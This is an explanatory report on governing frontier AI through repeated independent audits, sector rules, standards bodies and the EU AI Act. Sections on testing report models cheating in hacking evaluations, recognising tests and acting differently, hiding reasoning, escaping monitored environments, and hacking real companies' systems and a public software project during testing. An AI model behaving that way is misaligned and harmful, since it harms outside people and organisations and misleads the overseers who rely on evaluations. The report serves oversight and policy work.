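# Governing frontier AI through repeated independent testing, sector rules and international standards bodies

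## The three parts and what each is meant to do

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, governments, scholars and the companies themselves have proposed many plans for governing these models. The plans often combine the same three parts: repeated testing by people outside the company, rules applied by the regulators of particular industries, and an international body that sets common requirements.

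The system has three parts because frontier models are used in many industries and change quickly. Developers sell access through chatbots and through programming interfaces that any other firm can build on, so one model may summarise patient notes in a hospital, sort loan applications at a bank and help an airline plan its maintenance. The leading model also changes every few months. On an index that Epoch AI, a research group, compiles from many capability tests, the lead passed from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to o1 in December, to Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025 and to OpenAI's o3 sixteen days later. A law that takes three years to pass will apply to a different generation of models from the one its drafters had in mind.

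Regulation is also difficult because a regulator's powers mostly stop at its own country's border, while customers abroad can often use a new model on the day of its release. Open-weight models make this problem worse. Their developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter the models, and nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

### What each part adds

Developers already test their own models. Many also publish a safety framework, a document describing how the company assesses severe risks and decides whether to release a model. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). These frameworks often contain if-then commitments, such as a promise to tighten security and monitoring if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The commitments have had some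 effect, since several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 when they could not rule out that kind of help. Some companies also periodically publish a risk report, which assesses the risks their models still pose with safeguards in place. However, the company sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established way to validate, before a model is released, the developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

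Independent evaluation is the testing of a model, or the review of a developer's risk claims, by people the developer does not control. The evaluator may be a private firm, a non-profit group or a government body. The two public evaluators that matter most here are CAISI, the US federal centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no power to penalise developers. A pre-release review is an evaluation done before a model becomes available to the public.

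A single review can soon go out of date, because users find new abilities after launch and developers attach new tools or give a model more time to reason. A company may also use a model inside its own business (internal deployment) well before launching it, or without ever doing so. Repeating the tests helps with all of this, but it does not fix a poor test, and performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

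Laboratory tests also cannot establish how an AI will perform on a hospital ward. Governments use sector rules to deal with this. These are legal duties that apply to AI because of where people use it, such as in medicine, banking or aviation. Regulators in these fields know which errors are acceptable in each setting, and they already have legal power over the hospital, bank or airline that buys the AI. They can do much less about dangers that begin earlier or outside their sectors. A hospital would struggle to detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training, and someone who asks a chatbot at home for help with a pathogen may never deal with a regulated industry.

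An international standards body deals with differences between countries by writing technical standards, which are agreed written methods or requirements. If each country writes its own test for the same hazard, developers have to repeat the same work and regulators struggle to compare the results. A shared standard can ease both problems, though it binds nobody unless a law or contract makes it binding. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) says recognised standards give companies easier entry to foreign markets, less duplicate compliance and lower exposure to liability. It also warns that standards fail when they become rigid or when narrow interests capture them. Most plans in this field face a related risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour the firms it regulates. The risk is clear where a handful of firms hold much of the expertise.

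The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compared 24 countries' preparedness for governing frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The results are not meant as a ranking, and a survey of public documents will miss whatever governments do in private. Even so, the pattern suggests that countries find it easier to set up institutions than to make testing and accountability work.

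### Four jobs that proposals often merge

Regulating a product involves four jobs: writing the standard, testing the product against it, deciding whether the product may go on sale, and punishing breaches. Plans for AI often implicitly give several of these jobs to one institution, whereas older industries tend to split them.

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), uses children's products in the United States as an example. Independent laboratories test the product. A laboratory's report is only evidence, because testing in the technical sense does not include an attestation, the formal statement that a product meets its requirements. A certifier, or in some schemes the manufacturer, issues that statement. Public authorities back the tests with civil and criminal penalties, import checks and a recall system. According to the National Academies, the US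 scientific advisory bodies, a regulator makes the separate decision to approve or disallow the product for sale, drawing on the evidence.

This system also includes repeated testing, called surveillance. Private certifiers of radio transmitters in the United States must obtain samples from suppliers or the market, test them again and report each year to the Federal Communications Commission. This is simpler than retesting a frontier AI model, because the certifier is checking whether the factory still makes the radio that passed, whereas an AI developer may have deliberately changed the model since its last test.

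A standards body normally only writes standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) states that it "does not perform certification or issue certificates". Separate certification bodies, most of them private, check companies against its standards, and national accreditation bodies can check the certifiers. These roles are separate because they have different requirements. A standard draws its authority from consensus among the people who will use it, which takes committees and technical knowledge to reach. Testing requires laboratories, and certification requires a decision-maker free of commercial pressure. Blocking a sale or imposing a fine requires legal power over a company, which a standards body does not have.

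Even a standard with great legal weight gets that weight from a statute. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) describes how European standards bodies write standards at the European Commission's request, and a company that follows them can be presumed to conform with the EU's AI Act.

Some plans depart from this pattern by having a standards body test or certify. Others rely on a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry, usually under a public supervisor. In the summer of 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all called for outside testing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that July that they disagreed over whether government alone should have the final say.

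### Where the scheme comes from

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper published in July 2023. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a statute. They argued that regulation needed a process for setting safety standards, a way for regulators to see what developers were doing, and a means of securing compliance. They described two approaches to compliance, over which the field is still divided. A supervisory authority can penalise a company after it breaks a rule, or the state can require a licence before the company releases a model, as it does in air travel, drug manufacturing and banking. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities.

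The paper's 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In a summary of the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called suspicion of these industry ties healthy and listed regulatory capture among their open questions. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) still used the paper as the academic example among five proposals that had shaped the American debate. They found that most of the five depended on skilled people and sound processes, and that there was no consensus about which techniques best reduce risk.

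Miles Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, from June 2025, offers a simpler division. Brundage, who co-wrote the white paper while at OpenAI, uses "standards" to mean any detailed, mutually agreed account of what counts as safe and secure enough, which need not be a formal technical standard. Incentives are whatever makes a developer follow the standards. He prefers fines under a US federal law, with added pressure from insurers, investors and procurement officers. Evidence shows outsiders that the developer has complied, and it can come from company disclosures, external assessment or protected whistleblowers. The scheme helps to spot a missing piece, since many plans have standards and evidence but no incentive. It has no separate category for the release decision, on which the plans of 2026 differ most.

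### Five questions about enforcement

In a hypothetical case, an outside evaluator reports that a model has failed a biological-risk test two weeks before its planned launch. Even with its safeguards on, the model gave untrained people usable help in growing a dangerous virus. The answers to five questions determine what happens next.

1. Is the model covered? The law may apply only above a certain amount of training computation, or only to models on public offer. Below that line the failed test may have no legal consequence.
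2. Does the evaluator get access? The company may have allowed five days with the public version when the evaluator needed a month and a version without safeguards. On those terms the evaluator might have missed the failure altogether.
3. Is the finding reliable? The company may reply that the help amounted to textbook material. Errors run the other way as well, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and a model that passes may still be dangerous.
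4. Who may act on it? Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop sit in different hands. Evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop". The power to delay the launch may lie with a regulator, with the company's own board, or with nobody.
5. Does the penalty change conduct? A company can treat a fine smaller than the profit from an early launch as a cost of business. A fine that arrives a year later does nothing about an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

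A good answer to one question cannot make up for a bad answer to another. For example, heavy fines achieve little if the evaluator never examined the model, and even a flawless test is of little use when nobody has the authority to act on the results. The same five questions are the criteria for judging every law and proposal that follows.

### Should the rules attach to the company instead?

Deciding what the rules should cover is hard, and some argue that most plans target the wrong thing. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should mainly regulate large developers rather than particular models or their uses.

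Their case begins with the usual trigger for regulation, the amount of computation used to train a model. A 2024 California bill set the threshold at 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released a preview of o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, which improved through reinforcement learning and extra computation when answering. The smaller model almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Computation is also awkward to count, because lawmakers would have to decide whether to include the generation of synthetic training data, or a training run that crashed and restarted. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would avoid the counting, but it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities, since they could stay outside the law by not finding them.

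They think rules on how AI is used work no better, because users can rarely detect a flaw that arose in training and the burden of complying is spread widely. They suggest that under a 2025 Texas bill, a small business might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the post.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier developers should be regulated more like banks than like drug makers. Regulators can focus on the pill itself because it does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. They supervise the whole bank because its products can turn dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail. Some of the worst failures at a frontier developer, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee, are likewise not properties of any model. As an illustration, they suggest covering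 any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and development. Such a company might report regularly on new capabilities and on its tests, and regulators would not have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object more to the trigger than to testing. They think a covered company might have to use independent safety auditors, and they leave some room for rules on models and uses. In the invented case, a trigger based on spending would bring the developer under the law whatever the model's size, but someone would still have to test the model and someone would need the power to delay it.

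They also address two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. They reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating linked firms as one, and that evasion would be conspicuous among so few developers. The second, which troubles them more, is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those companies' systems. The lag may be short. Since January 2026, by Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. If the developer of such a model spends less than the trigger, or works in a country without the rule, a law aimed at the largest companies gives the public little more than four months before a model it doesn't cover catches up.

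## Independent evaluation: what evaluators examine and how reliable the results are

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want the law to cover the whole company, also co-wrote the most detailed plan for examining one, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper's 48 authors come from universities, testing organisations and think tanks, and do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

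Under one definition, an auditor verifies what a developer claims about safety and security, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require information that the public cannot see. Someone who tests the public version of a chatbot may find faults, but cannot tell whether the company followed its own release rules or left an unfavorable result out of its report.

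### What an auditor would check

The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour by the system; theft of models or user data; and social effects, such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor compares the company's conduct with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

Brundage and colleagues insist that auditors examine the company as a whole because an accurate finding about one part can lead them to misjudge the overall danger. They call this an abstraction error. A company's flagship chatbot may be well controlled while an internal research model has wider permissions and weaker safeguards. Engineers may loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the audit, so the product on sale differs from the one the auditor examined. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm inside software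 that has it take many actions in sequence. Good security on the public service gives little protection if the training servers are exposed, because a thief who copies the model gets it without the safeguards.

An auditor has to understand the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run that the company did not disclose. Release checklists, incident logs and staff interviews help show whether people follow the written policy when a launch is close.

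### Access and levels of assurance

At a minimum, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to query the system through its API without tight limits on volume. Stronger conclusions may require access to the model's internal workings or permission to retrain it. Auditors also need a version without safeguards to find out the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed.

Companies have reason to worry about leaks. Proposed remedies include work on company premises, locked-down devices and secure test environments. Secure environments would also stop the company from watching the tests and training its next model to pass them. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has tried one with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.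 That could damage the company's reputation, but the auditor would still not have access.

Audits differ in depth, so the paper grades them by how much confidence a reader can place in the result.

| Assurance level | Length and rough cost | Main access | What the auditor can still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several model versions through an interface; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
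| 2: moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Partial access to internals; samples of training and test logs; staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment | Possibly early 2027 |
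| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; short-notice inspections by several teams | Evasion techniques that the designers did not foresee | Possibly late 2027 |

A typical finding at level 1 is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, an auditor might report having reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. The highest level borrows from arms control and is meant to convince a party that expects cheating, such as one government checking another's compliance with an agreement.

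Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Both aims are modest, since neither level would reliably expose a company that set out to deceive its auditor. The cost is also modest. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research, the threshold Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, a $1 million audit would cost 0.1% of the research budget. Qualified auditors may be harder to find than funding. Many of the experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them.

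### Who decides what to test

In the industry's account, the developer has more control. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, described its members' practices in *Third-Party Assessments*, which lists three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm the company's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise that the company lacks. The Forum acknowledges that repeating tests often reveals subtle problems, such as scoring errors or results that change with the wording of a question. It also wants reviewers to ask whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only the ability to solve puzzles.

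Under this approach, developers engage outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and outside work adds to internal testing without replacing it. This makes some sense because the company's own staff know the system best and few outside organisations can do the work securely. But it lets a company that expects a bad result limit what outsiders examine. Brundage and colleagues would instead let auditors choose their own measures and widen the inquiry when something looks wrong. They also propose standard contract terms, partly to stop companies from seeking out a lenient evaluator.

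*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that industry-led standards and audits lack credibility, and that a fixed rulebook written by anyone else would soon be out of date. It proposes a permanent board to maintain standards for conducting AI audits, which are separate from standards for the AI systems themselves. The board would promote audits of the development process as well as the finished product. The paper's reason is that an attacker can corrupt training data without leaving a perceptible trace in the final model, so an inspector who sees only that model could miss the corruption.

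Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has supervised the auditors of US public companies since the Enron accounting scandal. Government would have final approval of the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Revoking accreditation would discipline careless evaluators, but the proposal would not give anyone the power to hold back a model that failed an evaluation.

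### Why one test before release is not enough

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Developers retrain models, change the filters around them and route requests to different versions. Manheim and colleagues point out that in less than a year, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's underlying model and then enabled it to handle images. They doubt that a standard suited to the original product would have been adequate by the end of 2023.

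A model can also become more dangerous while its parameters stay the same. Early language models only produced text, and people assumed they could not carry out projects with many stages. Then in early 2023 a program called AutoGPT used several copies of a model to pursue a plan step by step. According to Manheim and colleagues, no internal audit had tested for this, because nobody was yet using models that way. In biology, they add, a model that poses no risk today may pose one later because separate design software has improved.

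Tests also become less useful over time. Once leading models answer almost every question on a benchmark correctly, the benchmark is saturated, and evaluators can no longer use it to tell whether the next model is slightly or vastly more capable. Questions also leak to developers. Manheim and colleagues cite the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, where it emerged that OpenAI had access to Epoch AI's questions and many of the answers. Even a company that never trains on such material can use it to choose between versions of a model, and the chosen version's score will then overstate its ability.

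### Fixed intervals or capability triggers

The simplest rule is to repeat the tests every six or twelve months. A regulator can easily see whether a company has missed a date, but AI does not improve at a fixed rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Between annual tests, task length would grow almost threefold at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

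The alternative is to test again whenever a model's abilities rise by a set amount. This concentrates testing where the danger is growing, but it requires someone to measure those abilities continually. If the developer does the measuring, it has the same incentive not to look that Ball and Ramakrishnan identified in capability-based laws. There is also no agreement on how large an increase should trigger a new test. And a company that dismissed half its security team while its models stayed the same would not have to be tested again.

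Brundage and colleagues combine the two approaches. They suggest a deep review of governance and safety culture once or twice a year, a further review after events such as a training run, a release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Each certificate would list the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of those changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed the change. This sensibly puts the burden on the company, which has a reason to cooperate with the next review if it wants to keep its certificate. How strong that reason is depends on how much the company needs the certificate to satisfy customers, insurers or the law.

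### What extra rounds of testing add

Suppose a test catches a dangerous ability 80% of the time. If the rounds of testing are independent, the chance of catching the ability at least once in *n* rounds is 1 − 0.2ⁿ, which is 96% for two rounds and 99.84% for four.

The calculation fails if the rounds share a flaw. At the extreme, the missed 20% might all be models that recognise the test and hide the ability every time, so four rounds would catch no more than one round would. In a milder case, this kind of test can never expose one dangerous model in ten, but catches eight-ninths of the others in each round. A single round still catches 80% of all dangerous models, but adding more rounds can never raise the total above 90%.

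| Rounds | Rounds are independent | One dangerous model in ten always escapes | Every miss has the same cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 88.9% | 80% |
| 4 | 99.84% | 89.99% | 80% |

A second evaluator using a different method may add more information than a fourth round of testing by the first evaluator. More rounds also produce more false alarms. If each independent round has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, the chance that at least one of four rounds will do so is 18.5%. A rule that blocked a release after any failure would need a quick way to check whether the failure was real.

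Shared flaws are a concern because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Anthropic examined its Claude Mythos 5.2 model with tools that read its internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts, an automated judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure for three recent predecessors was between 32% and 36%. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, the 43% figure is a reason for caution about the audit's results but can't be used to correct them.

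### Cheating and weaker monitoring

The best public numbers on unreliable tests come from AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in mid-2026. The institute sets models hacking exercises in simulated networks, where they must find a hidden string of characters without leaving a defined scope. It counted a run as cheating if the model left the scope or broke an explicit rule to reach the goal. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. A second AI model read the full record of each run and flagged suspect actions, and staff compared its results with cases they had identified by hand.

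All five models in the analysis tried to cheat. Each had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With samples of this size, chance alone could move each figure by two or three percentage points, so the gap between the highest and the lowest is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models may not be. AISI treats all the figures as lower bounds because its monitor will have missed some attempts. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and suspects that training methods matter a great deal.

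A model can distort its results by cheating successfully, which makes it look more capable than it is, or by hiding its abilities, which makes it look safer. To guard against inflated scores, AISI's staff read transcripts before publishing any capability result. They know of no successful cheating in their published figures, but they may have missed some. Checking takes time and does not always make a result reliable. Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit evaluator. Asking the models about their cheating was little help, since they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often left it out.

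*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Better training may explain this. But a lower count of cheating is reassuring only if evaluators can still see what the models are doing, and that has become harder.

In May 2026 AISI judged that existing oversight methods largely worked, but listed more than twenty ways they could deteriorate. Its researchers then used their pre-release tests to track the properties that make models possible to monitor. In December *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

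According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. An evaluator who relies on written reasoning may therefore miss a fairly long chain of thought.

The researchers also told models to escape from simulated test environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Those percentages exclude refusals, which made up 64% of Mythos's runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful. Its *How AI systems are becoming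 harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one AI model to review another as typical practice, and AISI's own count of cheating relied on this method.

### When the test itself does harm

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 passwords and other secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the models, still unreleased, had escaped from OpenAI's isolated environments during other tests but had not reached another company's systems. In the following weeks Anthropic and Meta said their models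 had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

AISI, a government evaluator, also had an incident that month. It had given models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards to measure what a capable attacker could do with them. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the most serious case, an agent tried to compromise a public software project, and a human maintainer stopped it. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that several cases came close to causing it.

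The test was partly at fault, because in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the permitted scope. That mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, since agents also went out of scope in runs with correct instructions. The activity began on 25 July. AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself, and its security staff noticed the activity through general network monitoring on 28 July. They stopped all the runs within about an hour.

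These incidents complicate the case for deep access. Auditors need the unrestrained version of a model to find the worst case, but that version is also the most likely to do damage if it gets out. A sealed laboratory lowers that risk, but the evaluator may then underestimate what the model could do with the tools a real attacker has. In its follow-up, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Security rules for evaluators therefore have to apply well before release, and to developers' own laboratories as much as to outside ones. OpenAI said in August that it would bring together government institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to work on shared practices for high-risk tests.

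Brundage and colleagues had already proposed that lawmakers legally protect auditors who act in good faith, provided that the auditors follow established best practice and that victims can still hold someone liable. After July 2026, best practice would have to include containment.

Making testing safer can temporarily reduce the amount of testing. After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring. AISI could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Any law that makes release depend on a test by one public body would have to specify whether a developer must wait out such a pause or may use another evaluator.

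## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, has a version of all three parts of this approach. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, companies that supply AI for uses such as hiring or medicine face sector rules, and European standards bodies write technical standards that help companies comply. Developers test their own models and may then put them on sale without a public body testing them first. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can investigate afterwards and fine a developer that broke the rules.

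These parts depend on one another. Suppose a software firm builds a loan-scoring tool on a model it buys from OpenAI. OpenAI is accountable for the model to the AI Office, a department of the Commission, while the firm is accountable for the tool to a national authority. The firm needs information from OpenAI to show that the tool is reliable, and both companies would like a technical standard that specifies how much testing is enough. In December 2026 the rules for OpenAI's model apply, but the high-risk rules for the loan tool do not, largely because the standards are late.

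The EU postponed the sector rules through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the Act. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before many of the original rules were due to start. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out what the AI Office and national authorities began to enforce on 2 August. Together, the two documents give this position for early December 2026:

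| Duty | Status | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose models: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Applies; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | AI Office |
| Models with systemic risk: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Applies; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | AI Office |
| Labels for chatbots, deepfakes and AI-generated content | Applies | AI Office or national authorities, depending on the system |
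| Bans on certain harmful practices | Applies; a ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent, or child abuse material, began on 2 December 2026 | AI Office or national authorities, depending on the system |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 | Mainly national authorities |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 | National authorities |

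### Which models carry the extra duties

The Act covers every general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It does not use the term "frontier model", but it adds duties for models with "systemic risk". Systemic risks come from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely, with significant effects on public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The Commission's examples include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over an AI.

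The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California's 2024 bill, so it covers more models, but it can still miss small, capable ones, the weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan identified. The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model on other grounds. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission must publish a list of the models it has classified.

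Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, sale or use. They must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models against theft.

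### The Code of Practice

Article 55 leaves much open, including how often to test and whether outsiders should take part. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter is for those whose models have systemic risk.

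Developers who sign the Code's safety chapter write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model. They update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Under the Code, they should also bring in independent evaluators unless the new model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they search early and fail to find anyone qualified. That last exception could matter because there are so few qualified evaluators.

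By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. (A separate code, on labelling AI-generated content, had more than 180 signatories a year later.)

Meta must still comply with the law even though it refused to sign. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Signing gives a developer a clearer way to comply, and the Commission takes a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. However, the European Parliament and Council state in the omnibus that codes of practice have "limited legal effect", and a signatory may still have to prove that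 it obeyed the law.

### What the AI Office can do to a developer

The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). It can begin by asking a developer for documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if the developer has provided sufficient information. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model's programming interface or source code.

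The Commission has much more power than a private auditor, because a developer that refuses it access risks a fine as well as damage to its reputation.

If the Commission is dissatisfied with what it finds, Article 93 lets it ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. If the developer offers commitments of its own instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

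All of these steps, even a recall, are formally requests to the developer. They have force because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer that ignores one. It can also fine a developer for supplying misleading information, withholding access to a model, or breaking the underlying rules, if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

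maximum fine = max(0.03 × turnover, €15 million)

For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is 3% of that, or €1.5 billion. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million. Because the limit is based on the previous year's turnover, it is a smaller share of current turnover for a company that is growing fast. If the same company's turnover has since doubled to €100 billion, the maximum fine is 1.5% of current turnover. Before imposing any fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it a hearing. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

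If the hypothetical developer's model failed a biological-risk test two weeks before launch, the Act would not let the evaluator stop the launch. The developer would have a legal duty to reduce the risk, and might break the law by releasing the model unchanged, but it would still decide whether to release. The AI Office would have to learn of the result, gather information, consult the board and evaluate the model, which is a lot to do in two weeks. The Commission would probably act after the launch, which would be too late for an open-weight model.

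### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate or fine them (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. In the first year, the AI Office relied on developers' goodwill. One of its officials said in March 2026 that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including the summary of training data that the law requires (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

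The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. They went to more than 30 developers, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Those with systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU. Mätzler adds that the document, titled "Simple request for information", was not especially simple.

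By then the Commission was under pressure over the July incidents, in which models being tested had broken into other organisations' systems. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) observes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that such a public threat over specific incidents was new.

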